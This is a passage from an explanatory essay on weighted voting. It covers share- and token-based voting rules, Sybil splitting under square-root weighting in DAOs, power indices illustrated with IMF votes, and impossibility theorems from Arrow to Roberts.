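Miller adds further conditions that narrow the set of possible rules. A *ratio rule* depends on supporters' shares as a fraction of the shares held by supporters and opponents together, and a *difference rule* depends on supporters' shares minus opponents' shares. In his example, a company has ten shares. Its difference rule passes a resolution if supporters hold at least four more shares than opponents, while its ratio rule requires them to hold at least 70% of the two sides' shares. When nobody is indifferent,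 both rules require seven shares. If supporters hold five shares, opponents two and indifferent shareholders three, the difference rule rejects the resolution because the lead is only three, but the ratio rule passes it because five out of seven is about 71%.

The right rule depends on the company. Miller suggests a ratio rule for founders who think they can safely ignore indifferent shareholders, and a difference rule for founders who fear that a small group will decide matters while everyone else is indifferent.

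Each family has a distinguishing property. A ratio rule gives the same result after the company buys back the shares of everyone who is indifferent. A difference rule gives the same result if a supporter and an opponent with equal holdings both become indifferent. *Share majority rules*, under which the side with more shares wins, are the only rules that have both properties, satisfy reallocation invariance, and follow the shareholders' choice when it is unanimous. They differ only in how they handle ties.

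This extends a theorem about votes between two options that Kenneth May published in 1952. May showed that majority rule is the only rule that treats voters alike, treats the two options alike, and makes an option win if it was winning or tied and one voter moves towards it.

May's theorem is about voters without shares. To apply it to companies, Miller added the condition that the distribution of shares among shareholders doesn't matter, which gives one vote per shareholder. He then replaced that condition with reallocation invariance, kept May's other requirements, and got one vote per share, with a tie when the two sides hold equal amounts. One vote per shareholder and one vote per share therefore rest on the same ideas about equal treatment. The disagreement is over whether to ignore how many shares each person holds or how many people hold them. A state with a register of citizens can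 give each person one vote, but a company that doesn't know who is behind its shares will find that rule hard to enforce.

### Sharing a reward

The arithmetic of splitting and pooling is the same when a group divides money, as *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) showed for Bitcoin. Bitcoin miners run computers that race to solve a puzzle, and the first to solve it gets the reward. A miner's chance of winning equals their share of all the computing power, so on average rewards are proportional to computing power.

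Chen and colleagues asked which other rules would be acceptable. They required that rewards are never negative, that the whole reward is paid out, that rewards don't depend on miners' names, and that nobody gains by splitting their computing power among several accounts or by pooling it with others. Only the proportional rule meets all these conditions. They also showed that the technology allows other rules, because a blockchain could estimate each miner's power by counting solutions to easier puzzles and then pay out by almost any rule its designers liked.

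If A, B and C have 45, 35 and 20 units of computing power, their average rewards are as follows.

| Reward in proportion to | A alone | A in three equal accounts | B and C separately | B and C pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares of power | 55.5% | 29.3% | 44.5% | 59.9% |
| Power | 45% | 45% | 55% | 55% |
| Square roots of power | 39.2% | 52.8% | 60.8% | 52.5% |

Squares reward pooling and square roots reward splitting. Under the proportional rule, neither makes a difference.

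The theorem assumes that miners care only about their average reward. In practice, a small miner might wait years to win anything, so miners form pools to get a steadier income. Chen and colleagues proved that if miners dislike risk, no rule that pays anything can treat everyone alike, stay within its budget and deter both splitting and pooling. But if the blockchain divides each reward among the miners in proportion to their computing power, instead of giving it all to one winner, nobody needs a pool to reduce risk and the proportional rule meets every condition again.

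The result applies only partly to voting, because miners who pool have to divide what they win, while voters who agree each get the whole outcome. B and C therefore gain from voting the same way whether or not their tokens are in one account.

### Square roots and the price of an account

Square-root weighting is the best-known attempt to limit the voting power of large holders of governance tokens. Someone who holds *w* tokens gets √*w* votes and keeps the tokens. DAO designers usually call this quadratic voting, although that name properly refers to a rule under which voters pay for their votes.

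With one account each, A has 6.7 votes, B has 5.9 and C has 4.5. A loses to B and C by 6.7 to 10.4, a wider margin than the 45 to 55 of a plain token count. But if A moves the tokens into three accounts of 15, each account has almost 3.9 votes and A wins by 11.6 to 10.4. The rule was meant to restrain the largest holder, yet A wins a vote that it would lose under one vote per token. If B and C also split their holdings three ways, they have 18 votes and A loses again. Everyone then has a reason to keep splitting. If the smallest possible account holds one token, A, B and C end up with 45, 35 and 20 votes.

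Defenders of square-root weighting reply that people on a blockchain pay fees to move tokens into a new account and to vote from it. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to test whether such costs are enough to deter an attacker from splitting tokens across accounts. An attacker with *a* tokens pays a one-off setup cost *p*, then a cost *s* to fund each account and a cost *v* to vote from it. Each account may also need a minimum balance *m*.

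Their general result covers any rule under which an account's votes depend only on its balance. Suppose an account with *m* tokens gets some positive number of votes, *f*(*m*). Someone with *a* tokens can fill ⌊*a*/*m*⌋ such accounts and get at least ⌊*a*/*m*⌋ × *f*(*m*) votes. A fee for each account has the same effect as a larger *m*. So a large holder's votes can always grow at least in proportion to their tokens, whether the rule uses square roots, a cap, a sliding scale or one vote per account.

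In the model, with square-root voting, an account holding *x* tokens yields √*x* votes and uses up *x* + *c* tokens, where *c* = *s* + *v* is the sum of the two fees on each account. Votes per token, √*x*/(*x* + *c*), are highest when *x* = *c*, so the attacker does best by putting *c* tokens in each account. This gives the attacker (*a* − *p*)/(2√*c*) votes, apart from rounding.

If the fees come to one token per account and setup is free, A can have about 22.5 votes, B 17.5 and C 10. These votes are proportional to their tokens, so A loses to B and C together, as in a plain token count. Higher fees reduce the number of votes without changing the proportions, and doubling the fees reduces an attacker's votes by only about 29%.

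Bennett and colleagues then applied the formula to 50 real proposals, the ten most recently completed in each of five DAOs as of April 2026. For each proposal, they calculated the cost of matching the votes of all participants. They compared this cost under one vote per token and under square-root weighting, with an attacker who splits tokens among accounts.

| DAO | One vote per token | Square-root weighting | Times cheaper |
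|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | 1,472 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | 1,820 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | 1,172 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | 3,006 |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | 4,039 |

If the $74,900 for Uniswap were held in a single account, it would provide only about 1/259 of the votes needed. The attack is even cheaper under rules that discount large balances more steeply. For example, if votes grow with the fourth root of the balance, matching Uniswap's voters costs about $1,300.

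These figures assume that honest voters keep their tokens in the accounts they actually voted from, under a rule that gave them no reason to split their tokens across accounts. If they all split as efficiently as the attacker, votes would be proportional to tokens again and the attack would cost about as much as under one vote per token. The discount therefore measures how much an attacker gains when ordinary members don't bother to split, or don't know that they should.

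The calculation also holds turnout fixed, though Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that a visible attack might bring out defenders. On average, holders vote only about 5% of a DAO's tokens, so turnout could rise a lot. If Uniswap's turnout were at that average and holders voted all the remaining tokens too, from accounts of similar sizes, the cost would rise about twentyfold to $1.5 million, still far less than $302.6 million.

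### Counting heads when identities are free

One vote per person also fails if people can create extra identities. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) calls a rule false-name-proof if nobody ever gains by casting extra votes. Majority rule doesn't meet this standard because a voter on the losing side can open more accounts until that side wins.

If people can freely cast extra votes under false names, a voting rule can make very little use of the vote count. Suppose a rule treats yes and no alike, and each side already has at least one vote. Another yes vote must not make yes more likely, or supporters would cast it under a false name. It must not make yes less likely either, or an honest supporter would do better not to vote. A count of 100 to 1 must therefore give the same result as 1 to 1, which is a fair coin toss. Only a unanimous vote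 can give anything other than a coin toss. Conitzer identified every such rule for any number of options in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2007). Each rule either picks an option at random, or picks two at random and tosses a coin between them unless all the voters prefer the same one.

Wagman and Conitzer then suppose that each extra vote costs a fraction *c* of what winning is worth to the voter. The best rule now gives the leading side a 50% chance of winning, plus *c* for every vote of its lead, so an extra vote is never worth more than it costs. If *c* is 0.15, a lead of one vote wins 65% of the time, a lead of three wins 95% of the time, and a lead of four always wins. As the number of voters grows, leads too small to guarantee a win become rare, and the rule almost always picks the side that would have won under majority rule with everyone voting once.

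This works less well when the stakes are high, because *c* is the cost of an account divided by the stakes. If an account costs $5 and the outcome is worth $5 million to somebody, *c* is one millionth, and any lead below 500,000 votes leaves the result partly to chance.

Groups of voters can also gain by buying extra votes together. When two voters face two others and an extra vote costs *c* = 0.15, the two on one side can each buy one, which raises their chance of winning by 0.3. Wagman and Conitzer worked out the best rule that also withstands such groups. When *c* is 0.1 and between a third and two thirds of people prefer each option, this rule picks the minority's option at least 40% of the time in very large electorates.

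Giving each token one vote prevents people from gaining votes by opening more accounts, because a new account does not create new tokens. Tokens limit how many votes each person can cast, as a register of citizens does in an election, but the limit is the number of tokens the person can afford.

### Proof of personhood

Proof-of-personhood systems try to give each person one credential, so that a token system can tell how many people there are. Worldcoin uses biometric scans, BrightID uses people's social connections, and Gitcoin Passport collects evidence of identity called "stamps". If each person could have only one account, A would be limited to 6.7 votes and square-root weighting would work as intended.

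Bennett and colleagues describe three difficulties with these checks. They require people to give up some privacy, they exclude those who can't or won't enrol, and attackers can farm credentials or buy them from their owners. The checks therefore protect the vote only while credentials cost an attacker more than control of the vote is worth. In the example, A would need to borrow credentials from only two other people to get the three accounts that beat B and C.

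Other barriers do even less by themselves. A refundable deposit on each account ties up the attacker's money but doesn't use it up. A long holding period, like the one in the law of 1767, prevents attacks on short notice, but an attacker can fund the accounts months ahead. A fee that rises with each additional account a person opens could work in principle, but somebody would have to know which accounts belong to the same person.

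Bennett and colleagues therefore recommend combining rules. A DAO could require a proposal to pass both a square-root count and a plain token count. This would stop the $74,900 attack on Uniswap, because the attacker would still need to win the token count. It would not restrain somebody who already holds most of the tokens, since that person could split them across accounts and win both counts. They also suggest requiring a minimum number of verified people to vote in favour. This would be an obstacle for a large holder, who would have to persuade that many people or pay for their credentials.

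## Does a tenth of the votes give a tenth of the influence?

Giving each token one vote fixes how many votes each holder has, but not how often those votes change a result. Under majority rule, someone with 10 of 100 tokens may have a tenth of the influence, a third of it or none. If ten people hold 10 tokens each, they are all in the same position, so each has a tenth. If there are two other holders with 45 each, any two of the three can outvote the third, so all three have equal influence. If somebody else has 51, the 10 tokens never change the result.

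A tenth of the votes need not give a tenth of the influence, because a proposal passes or fails at a threshold. If it needs a majority of 100 tokens, 49 in favour has the same result as 5, and 51 has the same result as 95. A holder's tokens change the outcome only when they carry the total past the threshold, which depends on how everyone else's tokens are divided.

### Counting pivotal votes

A group of voters wins if its tokens together reach the threshold. A member of a winning group is pivotal if the group would lose without that member. Two standard measures, called power indices, count how often a voter is pivotal.

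The first is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who published it in 1965, although the British scientist Lionel Penrose had proposed much the same measure in 1946. To find the influence of voter *i*, take every possible combination of the other voters and count those that lose without *i* and win with *i*. Call this count η(*i*). With *n* voters there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations of the others, so η(*i*)/2ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that *i* is pivotal if all combinations are equally likely. To make everyone's influence add up to 100%, the normalised Banzhaf index divides by the total of all the counts instead:

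β(*i*) = η(*i*) / (η(1) + η(2) + … + η(*n*)).

When A, B and C hold 45, 35 and 20 tokens and a proposal needs more than 50, B and C can vote in four ways: neither in favour, only B, only C, or both. A's tokens change the result in two of these four cases, when only B or only C is in favour. If neither is, A's 45 tokens are too few, and if both are, the proposal already has 55. B and C can also each change the result in two cases out of four, so each of the three has a third of the influence.

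The second measure comes from Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, who published it in 1954. They imagined voters joining the supporters of a proposal one at a time, in random order. The pivotal voter is the one whose tokens bring the total to the threshold. The Shapley–Shubik index of voter *i* is the fraction of orders in which *i* is pivotal:

φ(*i*) = Σ *s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!

The sum runs over the groups that *i* turns from losing to winning, and *s* is the number of people in the group before *i* joins. The product in the numerator is the number of orders in which exactly that group comes before *i*. With three people there are six orders. Whoever comes second completes the majority, and each person comes second in two of the six orders, so this index also gives each of them a third.

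### What another token buys

Suppose A now buys tokens from B, one at a time.

| A, B and C hold | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index | Token lottery or water market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 35, 20 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 45%, 35%, 20% |
| 49, 31, 20 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 49%, 31%, 20% |
| 50, 30, 20 | 60%, 20%, 20% | 67%, 17%, 17% | 50%, 30%, 20% |
| 51, 29, 20 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% | 51%, 29%, 20% |

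The first four tokens give A no influence. The fifth lets A block anything that B and C want, and the sixth lets A decide everything. In the market for water, each of the six tokens buys A another hundredth of the tank. In the token lottery, influence exactly equals weight because there is no threshold.

Shareholders' influence also changes in steps. *De Facto Control* (Geronimo, 2017) describes a company whose three owners hold 50%, 49% and 1%. The largest needs one ally for a majority, and either of the others will do, so the owner of 1% has as much influence as the owner of 49%, though their dividends differ by a factor of 49. In an example from *Approximating power by weights* (Kurz, 2018), three large shareholders own 35%, 34% and 17%, and many small ones own the other 14%. Any two of the large shareholders have a majority, but none of them can reach one with only the small shareholders'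 help. The owner of 17% therefore has a third of the influence, and the small shareholders have none.

A voter can even have a vote that can never change the result. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, notes that Luxembourg was in this position from 1958 to 1972 in the Council of what is now the European Union. Luxembourg had one vote, and a proposal normally needed 12 of the 17 votes. Every other country had two or four votes, so their combined votes for a proposal were always even and could never total 11, the only number at which Luxembourg's vote would have made a difference.

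Changing the threshold changes people's influence even if nobody trades tokens. If a proposal needs 60 of the 100 tokens, B and C can no longer pass anything without A, and the Banzhaf index gives A 60% and the others 20% each. If it needs 70, A and B must agree, and C's 20 tokens never matter. If it needs 85, all three must agree, so each again has a third of the influence. But they have much less influence to share, because the chance that a proposal passes has dropped from one half to one eighth, if all combinations of votes are equally likely.

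### One large holder in an ocean of small ones

Influence does follow weight when every holding is small. Kurz cites Abraham Neyman's 1982 proof that, as the largest holding shrinks towards zero, the total gap between weights and Shapley–Shubik indices also shrinks to zero, provided the threshold is not too close to 0% or 100%. So if a thousand small holders together own a tenth of the tokens, and all the other holders are small as well, the thousand have about a tenth of the influence.

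This changes when one holder is large. John Milnor and Shapley studied such cases in a 1978 paper on "oceanic games", in which a few large voters face an ocean of countless tiny ones. A company with one founder and many small investors is roughly like this, as is a DAO in which a few delegates, who vote with other people's tokens, face thousands of small holders. Kiayias, Koutsoupias and colleagues apply the model to blockchains in *Pool Formation in Oceanic Games* (2025) and give simple formulas for one or two large holders.

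Suppose A holds 45 tokens and thousands of people hold the other 55. The holders join the supporters of a proposal in random order, and A's influence is the chance that A's tokens complete the majority. This happens if between 5 and 50 of the small holders' tokens have joined before A. A is equally likely to join at any point as those 55 tokens come in, so the chance is 45/55, and A has 82% of the influence with 45% of the tokens. The small holders share the other 18%, so one of A's tokens carries about as much influence as five and a half of theirs. In general, under simple majority, a single large holder with a share *w* below one half has influence *w*/(1 − *w*). One person who owns a tenth of the tokens therefore has a ninth of the influence.

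Large holders lose influence when they face each other. Suppose A keeps 45 tokens and B keeps 35, while C sells 20 to many small holders. By Kiayias and colleagues' formula, A has 56% of the influence, B has 6% and the small holders have 38%. B has so little because it is pivotal only in two unlikely cases: when it joins before A and at least 15 of the small holders' 20 tokens are already there, or when it joins after A and fewer than 5 are. If A and B hold 40 tokens each, each has only 25% of the influence, and the small holders have half of it with a fifth of the tokens. Two evenly matched large holders tend to offset each other, so each needs the small holders.

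A high threshold also reduces a large holder's influence. Suppose A holds 45 tokens, an ocean of small holders has the other 55, and a proposal needs 85. A then has only 27% of the influence, because A is pivotal only after at least 40 of the ocean's tokens have joined.

The Banzhaf index can give a large holder much more influence than its share of the votes. Petróczy calculated the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices for a voter with 20% of the votes when small voters divide the other 80% equally. With 50 small voters, the large one has 48% of the influence by the Banzhaf index and 25% by the Shapley–Shubik index. With 200 small voters, the figures are 98% and 25%.

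The indices differ this much because they make different assumptions about how the small voters vote. The Banzhaf index is the chance of being pivotal if each voter tosses a separate fair coin. With 200 small voters, the split is almost even nearly every time, so the large voter's 20% decides the result. Philip Straffin showed in 1977 that the Shapley–Shubik index is the chance of being pivotal if everyone votes yes with the same probability, drawn at random between 0% and 100% for each proposal. Many proposals are then so popular or so unpopular that the large voter cannot change the result. The 20% decides only when small voters with between 30% and 50% of all the votes are in favour, which happens a quarter of the time.

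### Money and votes at the IMF

At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, the money that each country contributes sets its votes. Each of the 191 members has a quota, which determines how much it must contribute. The IMF counts quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), a unit whose value depends on a basket of five currencies. The formula for votes is

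votes = basic votes + quota in SDRs / 100,000.

Basic votes make up 5.502% of all IMF votes (IMF, 2010) and are divided equally among members, which now gives each about 1,452. Tuvalu has 1,477 votes, so only about 25 come from the money it contributes. The United States has 831,394, nearly all from its contribution.

An IMF member cannot get more votes just by paying more, because the members decide the quotas together. In December 2023 they approved a 50% increase for everyone, which leaves voting shares unchanged, as Central Banking's *IMF members approve 50% increase in quotas* reported. Likewise, if every buyer in the water market brought 50% more tokens, the price would rise by 50% and nobody would get more water.

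The votes below come from the IMF (2025), as of April of that year, and the Banzhaf indices from Petróczy.

| Member | Votes | Share of votes | Banzhaf index, 50% threshold | Banzhaf index, 85% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 831,394 | 16.49% | 23.26% | 2.90% |
| Japan | 309,657 | 6.14% | 5.54% | 2.90% |
| China | 306,281 | 6.08% | 5.49% | 2.90% |
| Germany | 267,796 | 5.31% | 4.84% | 2.90% |
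| Brazil | 111,872 | 2.22% | 2.05% | 2.58% |
| Nauru | 1,480 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.05% |

Most IMF decisions need a simple majority of votes, but major ones need 70% or 85%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*. Under a simple majority, the United States has considerably more influence than its share of the votes, as a large holder does among many small ones.

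When a proposal needs 85% of the votes, the United States has a veto, because the other 190 members together hold only 83.51%. No other member can block a proposal alone. Yet the United States' Banzhaf index falls to 2.90%, the same as Germany's, although Germany has only a third as many votes. The index assumes that each country votes for or against at random, with equal probability. Support then hardly ever reaches 85%, and when it does, the margin is so small that losing Japan, China or Germany would sink the proposal just as losing the United States would. The United States loses very little influence by the Shapley–Shubik index. If the other members were replaced by a very large number of tiny voters, its influence would be 19.7% at a 50% threshold and 18.0% at 85%.

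The two figures differ because a high threshold makes it easier to block decisions and harder to pass them. The 2010 reform of the IMF's Executive Board shows how much the veto matters in practice. It required an amendment to the IMF's Articles of Agreement, its founding treaty, which needs acceptance by three-fifths of the members, together holding 85% of the votes. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017) records that members with 94.04% of the votes had accepted the amendment by January 2016. The total would still have passed the threshold without Japan, at about 88%, but not without the United States, at about 77%. The reform was held up until the US Congress approved it in December 2015.

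### When voters form blocs

Neither index accounts for who the voters are or what they want. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019) explains that the Shapley–Shubik index treats every order of voters as equally likely, while the Banzhaf index treats every combination of voters as equally likely.

Critics object that real alliances are not random. CEPR, a think tank in Washington, notes that members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, hold over 63% of the IMF's votes. It expects the few middle-income countries among them, such as Mexico and Poland, to vote with the United States. If the OECD members always voted together, no other IMF member, including China, would have any influence over simple-majority decisions, just as B and C have none when A holds 51 tokens. The Banzhaf index still gives China 5.49%. Formal votes are also rare on the Executive Board, which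 runs the IMF from day to day and usually decides by consensus, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMF and World Bank decision making and governance* (2020).

Other researchers have tried to include alliances in their measures. Petróczy describes an index by Fuad Aleskerov and colleagues that takes account of countries' regional and economic ties. With an 85% threshold, the group of countries that the Netherlands represented on the Executive Board scored higher than the United States. The accuracy of such an index depends on its estimates of which countries would side with each other, and these can change with every election.

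Defenders reply that power indices measure the voting rule, not the politics. Geronimo argues that if we know nothing about shareholders' preferences, it is fair to treat every alliance as equally likely. He wants Philippine law, which caps foreign ownership in some industries, to count influence as well as shares. In his example of owners with 50%, 49% and 1%, a foreigner who owned the 1% would be well within a cap of 20% but have as much say as the owner of 49%. Treating alliances as equally likely is reasonable for people who write the rules of a company or an international body, since they cannot know who will hold the votes in twenty years or what the disputes will be, but it is a poor way to predict next month's vote.

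But even when we know nothing about the voters, we still have to choose an index. Petróczy prefers the Banzhaf index for the IMF, partly because Dennis Leech found that the Shapley–Shubik index tends to understate the largest member's influence in such bodies. This choice depends on a judgement about politics as well as the rule, and it affects which threshold to recommend. Petróczy finds that a threshold of 58% or 59% would bring the members' Banzhaf indices closest to their weights. By the Shapley–Shubik index, if the other members were an ocean of very many tiny voters, the influence of the United States would match its weight at a threshold of about 86%.

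## Do the impossibility theorems about voting hold for weighted votes and for money?

Power indices describe votes on one proposal, which either passes or fails. A group that chooses among three or more options has a further problem. Boettke and Leeson, in *Hayek, Arrow, and the Problems of Democratic Decision-Making*, describe a city council that must decide whether to turn a vacant lot into a park (x), a parking garage (y) or a school (z). Suppose A, B and C make this choice with their 45, 35 and 20 tokens, and rank the options as follows.

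| Holder | Tokens | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | Park | Garage | School |
| B | 35 | Garage | School | Park |
| C | 20 | School | Park | Garage |

The park beats the garage by 65 tokens to 35, the garage beats the school by 80 to 20, and the school beats the park by 55 to 45. Each option loses to one of the others. If the group votes on two options and then votes between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes picks the result.

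The same cycle appears when A, B and C have one vote each. The unequal weights change the margins, but any two holders can still outvote the third. If A had 51 tokens there would be no cycle, because A would decide every vote.

### Arrow's theorem covers every set of weights

Arrow asked whether some other way of combining people's rankings could avoid such cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* gives the five conditions in their modern form:

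- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It produces a consistent ranking of all the options, perhaps with ties. If society ranks x above y and y above z, it also ranks x above z.
- If everybody prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose preferences society always follows, whatever the others want.
- Society's ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

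Arrow proved that no rule can meet all five conditions when there are more than two options. None of the conditions requires people to count equally, so the theorem applies to token-weighted votes as well as to one vote per person. Token majority meets every condition except the second.

The rankings in the table also show why the conditions conflict, and Denis gives a proof that uses the same pattern. It starts with a rule that meets all the conditions except perhaps the ban on dictators, and considers the smallest group that can force the ranking of some pair of options against everybody else. Suppose this group is A and C, who can put the park above the garage although B objects. Society can't then rank the school above the garage, because only C wants that, and C alone would be a smaller group getting its way. So the garage ranks at least level with the school, and consistency puts the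 park above the school. But only A wants that, so A alone would also be a smaller group getting its way. The smallest group must therefore be a single person. A second step uses unanimity and independence to extend that person's power from one pair of options to all of them.

People have tried to escape Arrow's theorem by giving up independence. In a Borda count, a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, multiplied here by the number of tokens each holder has. The garage gets 115 points, the park 110 and the school 75. But if the school drops out, the park beats the garage by 65 to 35, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Some critics of Arrow see nothing wrong with this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Gerry Mackie's objection that voters' opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot in 2000, were relevant to whether Americans preferred Al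 Gore to George W. Bush.

Giving up some consistency works less well. Gibbard proved that if society's strict preferences must be consistent but its ties need not be, every rule meeting the other conditions creates a group of oligarchs. Society follows them when they all agree, and each can block a ranking they oppose. In a token vote where one option ranks above another only when holders of 70 tokens prefer it, A and B are the oligarchs and C has no say. At 85 tokens, all three are oligarchs, and the park, garage and school tie. At 60 tokens, the park ranks above the garage and the garage above the school, but the park and the school tie, so even the weaker kind of consistency fails.

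### Lying on the ballot

The Borda count also gives C a reason to lie. If C ranks the park first and the school second, the park beats the garage by 130 points to 115, and C gets its second choice instead of its last. Counting only first choices gives B a reason to lie. The park wins with 45 tokens if everyone votes honestly, but if B votes for the school, which it prefers to the park, the school wins by 55 to 45.

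Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that any rule that uses ranked ballots, without chance, to pick a single winner has at least one of three properties: somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking, one person is a dictator, or no more than two options can ever win. This theorem doesn't assume equal votes either. In a yes-or-no vote by tokens, nobody can gain by misreporting their preference, but somebody has to choose the two options on the ballot, and in the example that person decides the winner.

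Both theorems assume that people might rank the options in any order. Majority rule works if the options lie on a line and everybody likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Suppose that A wants to spend 10 on the new building, C 20 and B 30. A budget of 20 beats any smaller one by 55 tokens to 45 and any larger one by 65 to 35. C has the fewest tokens but gets its favourite because it is in the middle. Nobody gains by lying. A, for example, could change the result only by claiming to want more than 20, which would move the budget further from the 10 it wants. In 1948 Duncan Black proved the general result for voters with one vote each, and it carries over if each token counts as a voter.

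### Tokens as lottery tickets

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, extended the analysis to rules that use chance. He began with examples he called unattractive, such as drawing one ballot from a hat and adopting its first choice, or drawing two options from a hat and letting the majority choose between them. He proved that every strategy-proof rule is a lottery over rules in which either one person's ballot determines the outcome or only two fixed options can win.

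Drawing two options at random and letting the tokens decide between them would give the park, the garage and the school a one-third chance each, whatever the weights, as long as any two holders outvote the third. But this method can also draw two options that everybody dislikes. Suppose a strategy-proof rule for ranked ballots must never choose an option when everybody prefers some particular other one. If there are at least three options, the rule must then be a lottery over dictators. The odds can't depend on anyone's ballot, so tokens can only set them in advance, as in the token lottery, where A dictates with probability 45%, B with 35% and C with 20%.

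This kind of efficiency is rather weak. Suppose there is a fourth option, a playground, and each person values their favourite at 1, the playground at 0.9 and everything else at 0. The token lottery is worth 0.45 to A, 0.35 to B and 0.2 to C, while the playground would be worth 0.9 to each of them. The lottery never picks the playground because it is nobody's first choice. Gibbard proved that a strategy-proof rule that never misses a gain of this kind must be a plain dictatorship.

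His main theorem also assumes ballots without ties. If A likes the park and the garage equally, a lottery over dictators needs a way to choose between them when A's ticket comes up. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that every way of handling such ties loses efficiency or strategy-proofness, even if the standard for strategy-proofness is much weaker. Efficiency here means that no other lottery would suit everybody better.

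Letting people score the options by strength of feeling does not by itself avoid the impossibility theorems. Aanund Hylland proved that strategy-proof rules based on such scores are also lotteries over dictators, if they respect unanimous first choices. Such a rule picks one voter at random and adopts that voter's first choice. Voters can exaggerate on a ballot without penalty, so a rule that gave more weight to strong feelings would encourage them to exaggerate.

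### Making people pay for their influence

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem as proof that populist democracy is impossible. The economist Amartya Sen concluded instead that rankings contain too little information for good social choices. Money can add information and make exaggeration expensive.

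The standard theory assumes *quasi-linear* preferences, meaning that each person's satisfaction equals the value they put on the chosen option minus what they pay. A unit of money is therefore worth the same to them however much they have already paid and whichever option wins.

William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the best-known method between 1961 and 1973. Everybody reports a value for each option, and the option with the highest total wins. Person *i* then pays for the loss that their presence causes the others:

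payment of *i* = (the highest total the others could have had without *i*) − (the others' total for the winning option).

Suppose A would pay up to 45 for yes, and B and C would pay up to 35 and 20 for no. These numbers now measure how much people want something, rather than how many tokens they hold. No wins by 55 to 45. Without B, yes would have won by 45 to 20, so B's presence costs the others a net 25, and B pays that amount. Without C, yes would have won by 45 to 35, so C pays 10. A doesn't change the result, so A pays nothing.

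Nobody can do better by lying. B would pay 25 for any report that keeps "no" winning, and if B reported less than 25, "yes" would win and B would lose an outcome worth 35 to B. A could make "yes" win by reporting more than 55, but would then pay 55 for an outcome worth 45 to A.

The method also settles the choice between the park, the garage and the school. The values below match the rankings that produced the cycle.

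| | Park | Garage | School | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 30 | 10 | 25 |
| C | 15 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Total | 45 | 50 | 35 | 30 |

The three totals are numbers, so they can always be put in order and there is no cycle. The garage wins. Without A, the school would have won, and without B, the park would have.

One person can manipulate the method by posing as two, which matters for tokens. In the yes-or-no case, A can open two accounts that each report 56 for yes. Yes then wins by 112 to 55. If either account were removed, yes would still win by 56 to 55, so neither account changes the result and A pays nothing. B and C could do the same by agreeing to exaggerate their reports.

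### Weights return as prices

Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 how much freedom money gives. If there are at least three options, people's values could be any numbers, and preferences are quasi-linear, every strategy-proof rule without chance picks the option *a* that maximises

*w*(A) *v*(A, *a*) + *w*(B) *v*(B, *a*) + *w*(C) *v*(C, *a*) + *c*(*a*),

where *v* is a person's value for the option, *w* is a fixed weight for that person and *c* is a fixed bonus for the option. The rule must allow at least three of the options to win. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (2010) calls the result the counterpart of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for quasi-linear preferences. *Almost Quasi-linear Utilities in Disguise* (2019) notes that payments of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves type can put any such rule into effect.

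So under the theorem, an organisation can use tokens as weights. If it counts A's values double in the yes-or-no case, yes wins by 90 to 55, and A pays 27.5, the smallest value at which A would still have won. With equal weights, A would have had to pay 55 to win. Doubling a person's weight therefore halves what they pay to override the others, whereas in the token lottery it would raise their odds of deciding. The bonus can protect the status quo. If all the weights but one are zero, the result is again a dictatorship.

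This escape depends heavily on the assumption about money. Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018), in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, found that it works for a slightly larger class of preferences, called parallel. A person has parallel preferences if the extra amount they would pay to get the garage instead of the school doesn't depend on how much the school costs them. Somebody with little cash might pay 20 more for the garage if the school is free, but only 5 more if the school costs 40, so their preferences are not parallel.

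Ma and colleagues considered rules that must handle all quasi-linear preferences and just one type of preference that is not parallel. Suppose such a rule is strategy-proof, doesn't use chance, lets every option win, never pays people, and never leaves anyone worse off than they would be with their least favourite option free of charge. They showed that it must be a dictatorship in which one person chooses from a list of fixed prices. With two options, all the preferences they study are parallel, so the impossibility arises only with three or more, as it does for ballots. The theorem covers only exact strategy-proofness. When the payments are small compared with people's wealth, lying probably gains them little.

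### Money that has to leave the group

In the yes-or-no case, B and C pay 35 between them, and the group can't simply return that money to the three. If it did so in equal parts, B would gain by reporting 30 instead of 35. C's payment is 45 minus B's report, so it would rise to 15, and B's third of the pot would rise from 11.7 to 13.3. No would still win. C has the same incentive to understate, but if both understate by enough, yes wins and they lose the decision they wanted.

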